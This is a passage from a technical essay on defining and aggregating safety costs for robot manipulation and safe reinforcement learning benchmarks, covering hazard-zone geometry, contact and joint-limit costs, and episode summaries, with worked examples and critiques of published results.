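If the evaluator shrinks the pan's zone from 10 cm to 8 cm, Policy A spends 6 steps inside it instead of 12. Policy A also gets 1 for hitting the shelf, so its episode cost falls from 13 to 7. Policy B never comes closer than 9 cm to the pan, so its cost falls from 40 to 0. Policy B now looks safer than Policy A, even though both robots move exactly as before.

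Calculating the buffer cost requires a distance for every step. Suppose Policy A passes through 9.5, 9, 8.5, 7.5, 7 and 6 cm on its way towards the pan and the same distances on its way out. Policy B spends 20 steps at 9.5 cm and 20 at 9 cm. These distances are consistent with the earlier table. The buffer cost uses a safe radius of 8 cm and a band of 2 cm.

| Cost from the pan only | Policy A | Policy B |
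|---|---|---|
| Indicator, 10 cm radius | 12 | 40 |
| Indicator, 8 cm radius | 6 | 0 |
| Buffer, cost proportional to depth | 25 | 30 |
| Buffer, cost proportional to depth squared | 69.5 | 25 |

The table leaves out the shelf because a buffer cost for the impact would need a margin in newtons. If the cost is proportional to depth, A scores slightly better than B. Squaring the depth makes B score much better, because A's two steps at 6 cm then contribute 32 of its total cost of 69.5. Both versions fit Lyu and colleagues' definition of g. Under either, A commits hard violations on six steps and B on none.

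How much an indicator cost changes with the radius depends on how the robot moves. Let N(r) be the number of steps the robot spends within r of the pan. For Policy A, N rises gradually because the arm passes quickly through many distances. For Policy B, N is 0 just below 9 cm, 20 at 9 cm and 40 at 9.5 cm. The order of the two policies therefore reverses at 9 cm, and an evaluator who rounds a radius of 8.9 cm up to 9 adds 20 to B's cost. The cost of any policy that hovers at a constant distance will jump like this when the radius reaches that distance.

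A proportional depth cost smooths out the cliff. With κ = 1,

Σ max(0, r − dₜ) = ∫₀ʳ N(s) ds

so it adds up the indicator counts for every radius from zero to r. The evaluator still has to choose the outer limit, but no single radius inside it decides the result. Publishing N(r) as a curve would be better still, because readers could then apply a radius of their own without access to the recordings.

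### Which part of the robot has to stay out

Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym's hazards as circles on the ground. Safety Gym's source code defines the default limits for placing objects as ranges of x and y. According to its documentation, Safety-Gymnasium accepts only two-dimensional coordinates for an object's location. Its hazard test compares the agent's distance from the hazard's centre with a single radius.

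Using a single distance treats the whole robot as one point. This is a mild simplification for a small wheeled robot crossing a floor, but less so for Doggo, the suite's four-legged robot. If the point is in Doggo's torso, a foot can be inside the circle without incurring a cost.

For an arm at a kitchen counter, the test fails in several ways:

- **The base does not move.** If the evaluator measures from the base of an arm bolted to the counter, the distance to a stationary pan never changes. The policy incurs a cost on every step or on none, whatever it does.
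- **Height does not count.** A gripper half a metre above the pan incurs the same cost as one touching it.
- **The rest of the arm is free.** Measuring from the gripper fixes the first problem, but the forearm can then sweep across the pan at no cost.
- **The hazard has a size of its own.** A frying pan 28 cm across extends 14 cm from its centre. A 10 cm zone around the centre ends inside the pan, and the gripper can touch the rim for free.

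Manipulation benchmarks differ on which parts of the robot count toward a violation. Lyu and colleagues define a heat violation as the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) or an object entering the heated zone. Their definition does not mention the forearm. In LIBERO-Safety, contact between any part of the robot and a protected object is a violation, but the force limit for delicate objects applies only to the gripper's fingers.

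An object in the gripper needs its own checks. An example task file from Cui and colleagues checks for contact between the robot and a perfume bottle, and separately for contact between a bowl and the same bottle. Without the second check, a robot carrying the bowl could knock the bottle over with it and commit no contact violation.

Whether the zone applies to the gripper or to the cup it holds can affect the count more than the zone's radius does. Suppose the distances for Policies A and B are measured from the centre of the gripper, and the cup has a radius of 4 cm. The near side of the cup is then 4 cm closer to the pan than the gripper's centre is. An 8 cm zone applied to the cup is therefore equivalent to a 12 cm zone applied to the gripper's centre, so all 40 of Policy B's steps count again, as do all 12 of Policy A's. Any steps that either policy spent between 10 and 12 cm from the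 pan now count too.

### The shape of the zone and whether it moves

Circles and spheres are popular because checking them takes one subtraction, but few kitchen objects are round in every direction. A rectangular baking tray of 40 by 30 cm fits inside a circle with a 25 cm radius, but about 39% of that circle is empty counter, so an evaluator using it penalises harmless movement. The largest circle that fits inside the tray has a 15 cm radius and misses 41% of the tray, so the robot can touch the corners without penalty.

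A box fits the tray exactly and takes little more work. If p is the tested point in the box's own coordinates and h holds half the box's length, width and height, the distance is

d = ‖ max(|p| − h, 0) ‖

with the maximum taken separately in each direction. Gymnasium-Planar-Robotics' source code, for simulated movers that travel in a plane, offers both shapes. The default is a circle with a radius of 11 cm, and the user can switch to a box or add a safety offset to the size of either. The offset defaults to zero, so a user who wants a margin has to ask for one.

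The most exact option is to measure the smallest distance between the robot and the hazard, using the detailed surface models that the simulator draws. This covers every link and needs no simplified shape, but it takes more computation and is only as accurate as the models. It also does not determine how far the danger extends. For example, a pan's handle is part of the same object as its base, but a robot may have to hold the handle.

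A hazard zone can also cover everything outside an allowed area. In Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, a robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever |x| exceeds a limit, so the zone is all the space beyond two parallel lines. Lyu and colleagues similarly place geofences near the edges of tables.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a zone moves with its object. If Policy A knocks the pan 15 cm along the counter, a fixed zone stays behind and covers an area that is now partly empty. Attaching the zone to the pan fixes this, but if the task is to move the pan, the gripper is then inside the zone on every step. The evaluator has to exempt the handle, or the gripper while it holds the handle. In LIBERO-Safety, some obstacles, including hands holding objects, move back and forth along a line or around a circle, and the contact test follows them automatically.

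### A margin of zero

In LIBERO-Safety, a violation occurs when the physics engine reports contact between the robot and a protected object. This detailed definition sets the safety margin at zero, although Cui and colleagues also describe the constraints as enforcing "a strict collision-free margin" between robot and obstacle. A violation ends the episode, which counts as a failure.

The same is true of the condition for the benchmark's collision-free demonstrations:

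𝒜(x(t)) ∩ 𝒪 = ∅ at every time t

Here 𝒜 is the space occupied by the robot and anything it is holding, and 𝒪 is the space occupied by obstacles. The condition rules out only overlap between the two, so a demonstration in which the robot passes a millimetre from a person's hand satisfies it.

With a contact test, nobody has to defend a radius or choose a simplified shape, and for a glass or a vase, contact is close to the harm itself. But the test does not measure near misses. On the easiest level of the tabletop-clutter suite, the policy π₀.₅ collided in 2.7% of episodes, and in 6.3% when Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects. In the remaining episodes, the robot could have cleared the obstacles by 10 cm or by 1 mm, and a policy that regularly clears them by 1 mm has little room for disturbances. Ending the episode at first contact also gives a light brush and a violent sweep the same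 result.

A contact test gives yet another ranking for the cup. Neither policy touches the pan, so both pass the test for the pan. If the shelf is a protected object, Policy A's rollout ends in failure when it hits the shelf, and Policy B's is a safe success.

### Measuring distance on a real robot

A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can compute any of these distances exactly. A real robot has to estimate them, usually from cameras, and the estimate may be off by more than 1 cm, the difference between an 8 cm and a 9 cm zone.

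Suppose an evaluator knows that distance estimates are never wrong by more than δ. Widening the zone from r to r + δ then guarantees that no real violation goes uncounted. With an 8 cm zone and an error of up to 1 cm, the evaluator counts every step with an estimated distance of 9 cm or less. Suppose the estimates happen to be correct, and Policy A has 10 such steps, 6 of them real violations, while Policy B has 20, none of them real violations. The evaluator catches every violation but ranks the policies in the wrong order, because B is penalised for the evaluator's uncertainty.

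A more accurate alternative to a single number is to report the cost as a range. A step certainly counts if the estimated distance is 7 cm or less, and possibly counts if it is 9 cm or less. Policy A's cost for the pan then lies between 4 and 10, and Policy B's between 0 and 20. The ranges overlap, so we cannot tell from these measurements which policy spent more time in the zone.

The wider zone makes sense for operating a robot, where a missed hazard is usually worse than an unnecessary detour, but the range is better for comparing policies. An evaluator who widens the zone should report r and δ separately, so readers can distinguish the reach of the hazard from the allowance for measurement error. Otherwise, a laboratory with poor cameras will report higher costs for the same motion than one with good cameras.

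Longer recordings may not narrow the range much. A camera mounted slightly out of place shifts every estimate in the same direction, so the errors do not average out. Policy B is especially vulnerable to this. It spends 20 steps at exactly 9 cm, so a constant error would tend to move all 20 across the line together.

Contact is easier to judge than distance on hardware. In a real-robot test by Cui and colleagues, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, with a fragile bottle standing between them. The policy π₀ knocked the bottle over. With an added safety filter that keeps the robot a set distance from obstacles, the robot went around the bottle and completed the task. They present a single case without trial counts, which shows that the filter can work but not how often. Anyone watching a video can see that a bottle has fallen, but it would take a calibrated measurement to tell whether a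 gripper passed 7.9 or 8.1 cm from a pan, which determines whether an indicator cost with an 8 cm radius records a violation.

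## Joint position, velocity and torque limits

Joint limits mainly protect the arm itself, unlike hazard zones, which protect the things around the robot. A joint that turns too far can hit a mechanical stop, one that turns too fast may be unable to brake in time, and too much torque (twisting force) can overload a motor or its gears. Manufacturers publish limits for all three, so evaluators don't have to invent them. However, the arm's controller or the simulator often enforces the same limits, in which case the cost may be zero for every policy.

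### Three costs for one joint

For a single joint, let q be its angle, ω its speed and τ its torque at one control step. The three costs are

c_position = 1 if q < q_min + b or q > q_max − b, and 0 otherwise

c_speed = 1 if |ω| > ω_max, and 0 otherwise

c_torque = 1 if |τ| > τ_max, and 0 otherwise

Here b is the width of a margin at each end of the joint's range that the evaluator also wants the joint to avoid. An arm with seven joints has 21 such costs. If an evaluator sums them instead of using a single flag, a fast swing that takes four joints over their speed limits adds 4 per step, while a collision adds 1.

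A joint's position limit can mean three things. The mechanical stop is the point where the parts of the arm block further motion. The controller limit is the angle at which the manufacturer's software refuses a command or halts the arm, normally before the joint reaches the stop. A benchmark designer chooses the evaluation limit, which can be much tighter than the other two.

With b = 0, the position cost is based on the controller limit, so it records few violations when the controller works. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* requires every commanded joint angle, speed and acceleration to lie within a permitted range. According to Franka Robotics, its control library also has optional functions that modify a user's commands to fit these limits. A policy could therefore command an impossible angle at every step without any violation appearing in the executed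 motion. An evaluator usually needs a strip wider than zero to distinguish policies by their joint positions.

### The limits of the Franka arm

LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 both use a simulated Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm. The angles and speeds below come from Franka Emika's *Panda Datasheet* (2019), and the torque limits are those Fan and colleagues cite for the same arm.

| Joint | Permitted angle | Maximum speed | Maximum torque |
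|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −166° to 166° | 150°/s | 87 N·m |
| 2 | −101° to 101° | 150°/s | 87 N·m |
| 3 | −166° to 166° | 150°/s | 87 N·m |
| 4 | −176° to −4° | 150°/s | 87 N·m |
| 5 | −166° to 166° | 180°/s | 12 N·m |
| 6 | −1° to 215° | 180°/s | 12 N·m |
| 7 | −166° to 166° | 180°/s | 12 N·m |

The joints have different ranges, so a 10° strip at each end removes 6% of joint 7's range and 12% of joint 4's.

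Evaluators also need the table for the right model. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* gives a maximum speed of 301°/s for joints 5 to 7 of this newer arm, although joint 6 is limited to 239°/s through the research interface. Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications*, whose speed limits match the newer arm, gives joint 6 a range of about 31° to 259°. Setting joint 6 to 20° is therefore allowed only under the Panda's limits, and 240° only under these. The torque limits are the same in both cases.

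### A joint near its limit

Suppose Policy A finishes its task in the invented kitchen by turning the cup so that its handle faces outwards. Joint 7, the last joint before the gripper, does most of the turning. Over eight control steps, its angle is 146°, 150°, 154°, 157°, 159°, 160°, 160° and 160°. It moves at most 4° per 50-millisecond step, or 80°/s, which is well under the limit of 180°/s.

| Strip width b | Cost begins above | Violating steps |
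|---|---|---|
| 0° | 166° | 0 |
| 5° | 161° | 0 |
| 10° | 156° | 5 |
| 15° | 151° | 6 |

If the robot then holds the cup still for two seconds, the joint spends another 40 steps at 160°. The position cost rises to 45 with a 10° strip and stays at zero with a 5° strip. Holding a joint 6° from its limit does no damage. It leaves little room to turn further, but that matters only if the task later needs that room. Position costs can therefore become large without any harm, and an evaluator who adds them to collision costs should have a reason for the relative weights.

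Fixed limits on angle and speed can also miss a real danger. A joint close to the end of its range may be moving too fast to stop before it gets there, even though its angle and its speed are both permitted. Another edition of Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* deals with this by lowering the speed limit as the joint approaches the end of its range. Leaving out a small offset, the limit for motion towards the upper end is

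ω_max(q) = min( ω_max, √(2a(q_max − q)) )

where a is the deceleration that the formula assumes. The square root is the highest speed from which a joint braking at that rate can stop in the remaining angle.

At an assumed deceleration of 200°/s², joint 7 may move at its full 180°/s with 81° left, at 80°/s with 16° left, and at 60°/s with 9° left. A joint at 157° that is turning outwards at 75°/s therefore breaks the combined limit, although it is 9° inside its range and moving at less than half its maximum speed. If it turns inwards at the same speed, away from the stop, the upper limit doesn't apply. A cost based on this formula comes closer to measuring danger than a fixed strip does, but the evaluator has to record each joint's speed and direction as well as its angle.

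### When the policy commands the gripper

In much of safe reinforcement learning, the agent controls the joints directly. Ji and colleagues give their four-legged Ant robot eight actions, each a torque on one hinge. If a hinge exceeds a limit, the agent's action caused it, and training can change that action.

Most VLA policies instead output a desired motion of the gripper, and a controller converts it into joint commands. For example, robosuite, the simulation framework behind LIBERO and RoboCasa, includes an inverse-kinematics controller, which calculates the joint motions that produce a desired gripper motion. By default, it expects 20 commands per second from the policy.

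This conversion has more than one solution. Six numbers describe the gripper's position and orientation, but the Panda has seven joints, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. For the same gripper path, one elbow position may keep every joint near the middle of its range while another pushes a joint into the costly strip. Controllers in robosuite can use the arm's initial joint posture to choose among these elbow positions. Changing the starting posture can therefore change a policy's position cost even when its outputs are identical.

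Posture affects speed as well. Consider a simplified arm with two links of 40 cm joined at an elbow. When the elbow is bent by an angle θ away from straight, drawing the gripper back towards the shoulder at speed v requires an elbow speed of

ω = v / (0.4 · sin(θ/2))

with v in metres per second and ω in radians per second. At a bend of 90°, drawing back at a gentle 10 cm/s requires 20°/s. At a bend of 10°, the same gripper motion requires 164°/s, which is above the Panda's limit for its first four joints. Nothing in the command distinguishes the two cases. A policy can learn to avoid stretching the arm out if its demonstrations show this, but it needs some indication of the arm's posture, from its cameras or from joint readings.

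Conversely, the gripper can move too fast even when the joints stay within their velocity limits. If joint 1 of a Panda turns at 140°/s with the arm at its full reach of 85.5 cm, the joint is within its limit, but the end of the arm moves at about 2.1 m/s, above the datasheet's maximum of 2 m/s. For a person standing nearby, the speed of the gripper matters more than the speed of any one joint.

A joint-limit cost depends on the policy, the controller and the starting posture, and on whether the evaluator calculates it from requested or executed motion. Comparisons between VLA policies are fair only if the controller and starting posture are the same. To investigate a violation, an engineer can replay the recorded gripper commands with a different elbow position. If the violation disappears while the gripper follows the same path, the posture probably caused it. Policies that output joint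 angles are easier to assess because their outputs specify the posture.

### Speed and joint-angle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium's Safe Velocity tasks reward simulated robots for running fast and charge them for running too fast. The cost is

c = 1 if v > v_limit, and 0 otherwise

For a robot moving in a plane, v is √(v_x² + v_y²), and for a robot moving along a line it is |v_x|. Both are speeds of the robot as a whole, so a robot can move its legs at any speed without incurring a cost as long as its body moves slowly enough. These tasks are therefore a precedent for limiting the robot's overall speed but not its joint speeds.

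The value of v_limit matters a great deal, but an imaginary running robot has no datasheet to take it from. One option is to train an agent without the constraint and set the limit at some fraction of the speed it reaches. We can't tell from the results published by Ji and colleagues whether the designers did this, but we can see how often trained agents exceed the limits. PPO, which ignores costs, had an average episode cost of about 944 with the Ant, 933 with the HalfCheetah, 960 with the Humanoid and 900 with the Walker2d. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so it exceeded the limit 90–96% of the time with these robots. Its costs were lower with the Hopper and the Swimmer, at 543 and 171. Across the six robots, adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%.

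These limits therefore restrict ordinary trained behaviour, not just rare excesses. That suits a test of learning algorithms, because an algorithm has to give up reward to comply. It would suit a safety evaluation less well. If designers derive a limit from a trained agent, a better training method produces a faster agent and so a higher limit, and a motion that failed under the old limit could pass under the new one. A limit from a datasheet or an injury study would not change with the training method.

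The tasks with two simulated hands do restrict joints. One of them limits a single forefinger joint, as described earlier. A harder version, Safety Finger, limits three:

| Forefinger joint | Available range | Range without cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° to 67.5° |
| 3 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° to 67.5° |
| 4 | −20° to 20° | −10° to 10° |

A step has a cost of 1 if any of the three joints leaves its permitted range, regardless of how many do. Each permitted range is the middle half of the joint's available range, so only one-eighth of the possible combinations of angles have no cost, although the hand can physically reach all of them. A finger bent to 70° breaks nothing and hurts no one, so these are purely evaluation limits. They test whether an algorithm can learn to throw and catch a ball with restricted joints, and a high cost in these tasks does not show that the hand would damage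 itself.

### The torque column in SafeVLA-Bench

Fan and colleagues take their torque limit from hardware. They count a rollout as unsafe if the motor torque on any joint of the simulated arm reaches 87 N·m at any step. None of their 22,500 rollouts, from 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, reached this limit.

Rescoring the rollouts with the torque cap raised to 176 N·m changed no result. This adds no evidence, because a rollout that never reached 87 N·m cannot have reached 176. Lowering the cap to 60 or 40 N·m would have been more informative, because some policies might have begun to exceed it before others.

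The raised cap does affect a summary of how stable the benchmark's rankings are. Fan and colleagues tried six moderate changes to their limits and compared the new rankings with the originals using Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The average was 0.84. The torque change scored 1 because it altered nothing, and without it the average is about 0.81. They point out that such results score 1 "for free" and also report an average of 0.75 over the cases in which a value changed.

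The same recordings contain plenty of hard contact, so the zeros don't necessarily mean that the policies were gentle. Contact force exceeded 200 N in 12.2% of the LIBERO rollouts and 40.3% of the RoboCasa-365 rollouts. A steady 200 N push at right angles to a 44 cm lever arm puts 88 N·m on a joint, and the Panda can reach almost twice that far. But most of these contacts were brief. In a typical violating rollout on LIBERO, the force stayed above the limit for a single control step. During such a short impact, the moving arm's momentum can supply the force without any increase in motor torque. The torque signal includes only the torque produced by the simulated motors, so it can show almost no change when the arm hits a cupboard hard.

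Another explanation is that the simulator prevents the motors from reaching the cap. According to robosuite, each simulated robot has its own torque limits, and its controllers also take an actuator range. If the motors for the large joints can produce at most 80 N·m, for instance, no policy can break an 87 N·m rule. The violation rates cannot confirm or exclude this explanation, because they would also be zero if the policy never needed much torque. Comparing the cap with the motor limits in the robot's model file would settle the question in minutes. In Ji and colleagues' Ant, each torque command must similarly lie between −1 and 1, so a cost for commands outside that range would always be zero.

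The single cap also hides overloads in the wrist. Joints 5 to 7 have a limit of 12 N·m, so a wrist joint could carry seven times its rated torque and still pass. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is lenient for these joints. A fairer rule would divide each joint's torque by its own limit and take the largest ratio:

u = max over joints j of |τ_j| / τ_max,j

Suppose joint 2 carries 60 N·m and joint 6, in the wrist, carries 15 N·m. The existing rule uses only the larger torque, so it records no violation. The ratios of torque to joint limit are 0.69 and 1.25, so the fairer rule records a violation at joint 6. This explains how the benchmark could have missed overloads in three of the seven joints, but not why the other four stayed below 87 N·m. If the simulator caps the wrist motors at 12 N·m, the fairer rule would also return zeros.

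No motor torque in these recordings reached 87 N·m, with these controllers and simulated motors. Sampling error is a minor concern. For one policy on one suite, zero violations in 200 rollouts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9% at 95% confidence, and the upper bound for the pooled rollouts is much lower. More rollouts would not help if the simulated torques cannot reach the cap. The zero counts also do not establish that the wrist joints stayed within their ratings, or that a real arm would stay below the cap. A real Panda has torque sensors on the link side of all seven joints, which also register external loads, so an impact that barely affects the simulated motor signal could produce a spike on hardware.

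An evaluator can check whether a torque rule can detect violations by including a deliberate overload. A scripted robot could press against a fixed wall with the arm extended, or try to lift a weight far above the Panda's 3 kg payload. If the torque column still reads zero, the rule cannot detect the problem it was written for. If the script triggers the rule, a zero for a VLA policy becomes evidence of low motor torque. Publishing each policy's highest ratio u would also help, because the current column shows 0.0% both for a policy that peaks at 30% of a joint's limit and for one that peaks at 99%.

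## From the cost of a step to the cost of an episode

Once an evaluator has settled the rules, every rollout produces a list of step costs. For each policy in the invented kitchen, the list has 200 entries, most of them zero. To compare the policies, the evaluator must reduce each list to one number, and the choice of method can affect which policy looks safer.

### Eight ways to summarise a rollout

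Let cₜ, which is 0 or 1, be the cost at step t, and let T be the number of steps. As before, the margin qₜ is negative during a violation. For the table, we assume that each robot makes one unbroken visit to the pan's zone, starting at step 20, and that Policy A hits the shelf at step 150.

| Summary | How to compute it | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ cₜ | 13 | 40 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Σ γᵗ cₜ | 9.5 | 27.1 |
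| Cost per step | Σ cₜ / T | 0.065 | 0.20 |
| Any violation | 1 if any cₜ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate events | Number of times the cost goes from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Longest unbroken run | Most consecutive steps with cₜ = 1 | 12 | 40 |
| Time at risk, pan only | Number of steps with qₜ < ε | 12 | 40 |
| Worst depth, pan only | Largest value of −qₜ, or 0 if none is positive | 4 cm | 1 cm |

Time at risk includes a warning band of width ε. In the time-at-risk row, the limit is 8 cm and the band covers the next 2 cm, while every other row uses the 10 cm zone.

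Policy A looks safer in five rows and Policy B in two, with one tie. The five rows that favour A all mostly measure how long the robot stayed near the pan, so they are not independent evidence. B does better on the event count and the worst depth, which ignore duration. A also exceeded the force limit by 60 N, but combining that with a depth in centimetres requires a shared scale.

Discounting makes the cost of a violation depend on when it happens. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 adds 0.37 times as much as one at step 0. If Policy B reached the pan at step 140 instead of step 20, its discounted cost would fall from 27.1 to 8.1, below A's 9.5, although B would spend just as long in the zone. Discounting is useful in training because it keeps the total finite for tasks with no fixed end, but a recorded rollout is already finite. Zhang and colleagues use a discounted sum for their training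 constraint but report an undiscounted sum in their results. Under a budget of 10, a Policy B that reached the pan at step 140 would meet the discounted constraint but have a reported cost of 40.

Event counts are sensitive to small movements at the boundary. If Policy B drifted out of the zone for one step halfway through its visit, its sum would fall only from 40 to 39, but its event count would double and its longest run would halve to 20. An evaluator can treat violations a few steps apart as one event, but then has to justify the maximum gap allowed.

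A yes/no summary avoids this problem, but it marks a rollout as unsafe if the scene starts in violation. Fan and colleagues found 17 such cases among their 22,500 rollouts. Twelve came from a single starting state in LIBERO-10, where the first recorded frame already had a contact force above 200 N. These cases changed no policy's safety rate on any suite by more than half a percentage point, but one bad scene could matter more in a benchmark with few starting states.

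### Brief impacts and lasting displacements

Fan and colleagues found that violations differ greatly in duration, so it matters whether an evaluation counts steps or events. The figures below are median durations over the rollouts in which each violation occurred.

| Violation | Longest run in steps, LIBERO | Longest run in steps, RoboCasa-365 | Share of steps in violation, LIBERO | Share of steps in violation, RoboCasa-365 |
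|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Arm touching itself | 20 | 8 | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Held object tilted past 15° | 24 | 57 | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Bystander object moved more than 5 mm | 42 | 47 | 31.1% | 19.6% |

Displacements last so long because the benchmark compares each object's position with its starting position. An object that the robot has nudged therefore stays in violation until the rollout ends, unless something pushes it back. An evaluator who added up violating steps would find that a typical displacement on LIBERO takes up about 40 times as much of the rollout as a typical force violation.

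Suppose a robot nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm at step 50 of a 200-step rollout and never touches it again. The displacement adds 150 to the sum. The same nudge at step 190 adds only 10, because fewer steps remain. A one-step impact adds 1, whether it reaches 260 N or 500 N. Under a budget of 25, a rollout with the early nudge would fail, but one with 25 one-step impacts against the shelf would pass.

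Counting duration makes more sense for a tilted cup, which can keep spilling while it stays tilted, and for heat, which can do more damage over a longer exposure. For displacement, an evaluator can assign a cost only to movement that takes an object further from its starting position than before in that rollout. The total then equals the largest displacement, so a 6 mm nudge has the same cost whenever it happens.

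Another option is to count each violation once, however many steps it lasts. Zhang and colleagues do this for violations that unfold over several steps, assigning a cost of 1 at the last step, but they apply their rules for corners and dangerous equipment at every step. A robot that bumps into the walls of a corner for 50 steps can therefore add 50 to the total, while knocking a knife off a counter adds 1. The reported cumulative cost mixes steps and events, so a reduction of 10 could mean ten fewer accidents or ten fewer steps spent bumping into the walls of one corner.

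Assigning the cost to the last step doesn't change an undiscounted sum, but it does affect training. The careless movement may come well before the knife lands, so the learning algorithm has to determine which action caused the cost. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

#### Ignoring violations that last one step

Because so many force violations last a single step, some might be errors in the simulated physics. The physics engine, MuJoCo, resolves contact once per step, and Fan and colleagues warn that this smooths brief impacts and makes their size partly an artefact. They therefore rescored their rollouts, counting a violation only when the force stayed above 200 N for at least two consecutive steps.

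The stricter rule removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. For the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90%, the share of unsafe rollouts fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. On RoboCasa-365, the share of successes with a violation fell from 38–56% to 26–46%. The benchmark's main finding, that successful policies often break safety rules, therefore does not depend on single-step readings.

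The rankings are less stable. Kendall's τ_b between the old and new rankings by safety rate averaged 0.72, and the top policy stayed the same in only 7 of 15 comparisons across suites and metrics. A reader choosing between two closely ranked policies should check which rule produced the ranking.

Fan and colleagues kept the original rule for their main results. This seems right for impacts, because a real gripper that strikes a hard shelf may also touch it only briefly. A two-step rule would discard these impacts along with the simulation errors, but would still count a long, steady push that exceeds the limit by 1 N.

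### The longest run as a measure of danger

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, make the opposite choice and give more weight to long violations. Their example is an agent that must get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area, where each step costs 1. Two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken violation lasts 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. They argue that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones, and that the agent learns more about where the boundary lies from brief crossings.

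Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For a rollout τ, let d(τ) be its longest run of violating steps and l(τ) its length. During training, an algorithm collects rollouts in batches. For a batch D,

MCC(D) = max over τ in D of d(τ) / l(τ)

EMCC = E[ MCC(D) ]

EMCC is the worst relative run in each batch, averaged over all batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for the first, middle and last third of training.

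In the hardest of their circle tasks, two safe-learning algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same cost rate over training, 0.11 per step. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst violations were much longer relative to the rollout. This result is more convincing because CPO's EMCC was lower even though CPO collected ten rollouts per batch and WCSAC collected one, and the maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value.

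Batch size weakens another of Eckel and colleagues' examples. In a Safety-Gymnasium task, the SAC-Lag algorithm had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58). They take this as evidence that SAC-Lag explored more safely. TRPO-Lag collected 20 rollouts per batch and SAC-Lag only one, so part of the gap in EMCC may come from taking a maximum over more rollouts.

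A policy that breaks the rules every time can also have a low EMCC. In three of the four circle tasks, TRPO-Lag learned to take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden area. Its final policies had an average cost of 9.0–9.4 per episode, well above the limit of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training. Eckel and colleagues point out that the violations are visible in the cost curve.

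EMCC describes training, but an evaluator of a finished policy can use the ratio d(τ)/l(τ) directly. It is 0.06 for Policy A and 0.20 for Policy B. The ratio suits hazards such as heat, where harm builds up without interruption. It is nearly useless for force, because the longest run in most violating rollouts on LIBERO is only one or two steps, however hard the impact.

### Rollouts that stop early, stand still or run on

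The sum also depends on how long a rollout lasts. Suppose a third policy never moves the cup and incurs no cost in 200 steps. A fourth gets its gripper stuck against the shelf at step 20 and pushes with 210 N until time runs out, which adds 180 to its sum. Both fail the task, but ranking by the sum alone would put the third policy above A and B, which succeed.

Whether an episode contains any violation also depends on its length. If a robot has a 0.1% chance of starting a violation at each step, independently of the others, it has an 18% chance of at least one violation in 200 steps and a 45% chance in 600. Episode length may partly explain why, in Fan and colleagues' LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 rollouts, 58% of failures contained a violation, compared with 22% of successes. Failed rollouts often run until timeout, so they offer more chances to break a rule. Clumsy policies may also both fail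 and collide more often.

Dividing an episode's cost by its number of steps removes some of this effect. Eckel and colleagues give the example of a simulated hopping robot whose episodes can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had lower episode costs than another algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Relative to episode length, its worst runs were longer, with an EMCC of 0.85 against 0.76, although TRPO-Lag's larger batches may explain some of that difference. Dividing by steps also lets a policy lower its score by waiting. If Policy A waited for 100 steps before putting the cup down, its cost per step would fall from 0.065 to 0.043, even though it spent the same time near the pan and put the cup down with the same impact.

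Zhang and colleagues tested what policies do when they cannot succeed at all. They gave them new goals and unfamiliar instructions in environments where the success rate was close to zero. The average episode costs were:

| Policy | Training | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | Reinforcement learning for task performance | 71.68 |
| SPOC | Imitation of demonstrations | 14.63 |
| Safety-aligned policy | Reinforcement learning with cost constraints | 2.20 |

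FLaRe's cost was almost 33 times that of the aligned policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high costs to risky behaviour such as repeated collisions. In an example log from their paper, a robot searching for a bed moves into the same door on consecutive steps. Each collision adds to the sum, so part of FLaRe's total may come from a few long runs of collisions with the same obstacle. Counting each run as one event would show how many separate accidents there were.

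The aligned policy often explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving. Stopping is a sensible response to an impossible task, and much better than ramming furniture, but it means the score of 2.20 combines careful movement with long periods in which the robot could hardly break a rule. Reporting the distance travelled, or the cost up to when the robot stopped, would separate the two.

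Zhang and colleagues also examined whether rollouts with higher costs were more likely to fail. The correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for the aligned policy, where the p-value was 0.0136. Because that p-value is above their 1% significance level, they conclude that the aligned policy's safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds.

The conclusion is too strong. The correlations and p-values imply about 190 rollouts for each policy, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.31 to −0.04 for the aligned policy's correlation, excluding zero. The data support a weaker link between cost and failure than in FLaRe, but they don't show that the link is gone. The correlation also doesn't establish causation, because collisions can make a robot fail, and failing can leave it more time to collide.

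In SafeVLA-Bench, inactivity explains little of the safety rates. Fan and colleagues looked for failed rollouts that counted as safe only because the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and a share of at most 7.2% in the others. Excluding rollouts without contact changed safety rates by at most 3.8 percentage points. The check would miss a robot that touches an object once and then freezes.

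### Separating safe failures from unsafe ones

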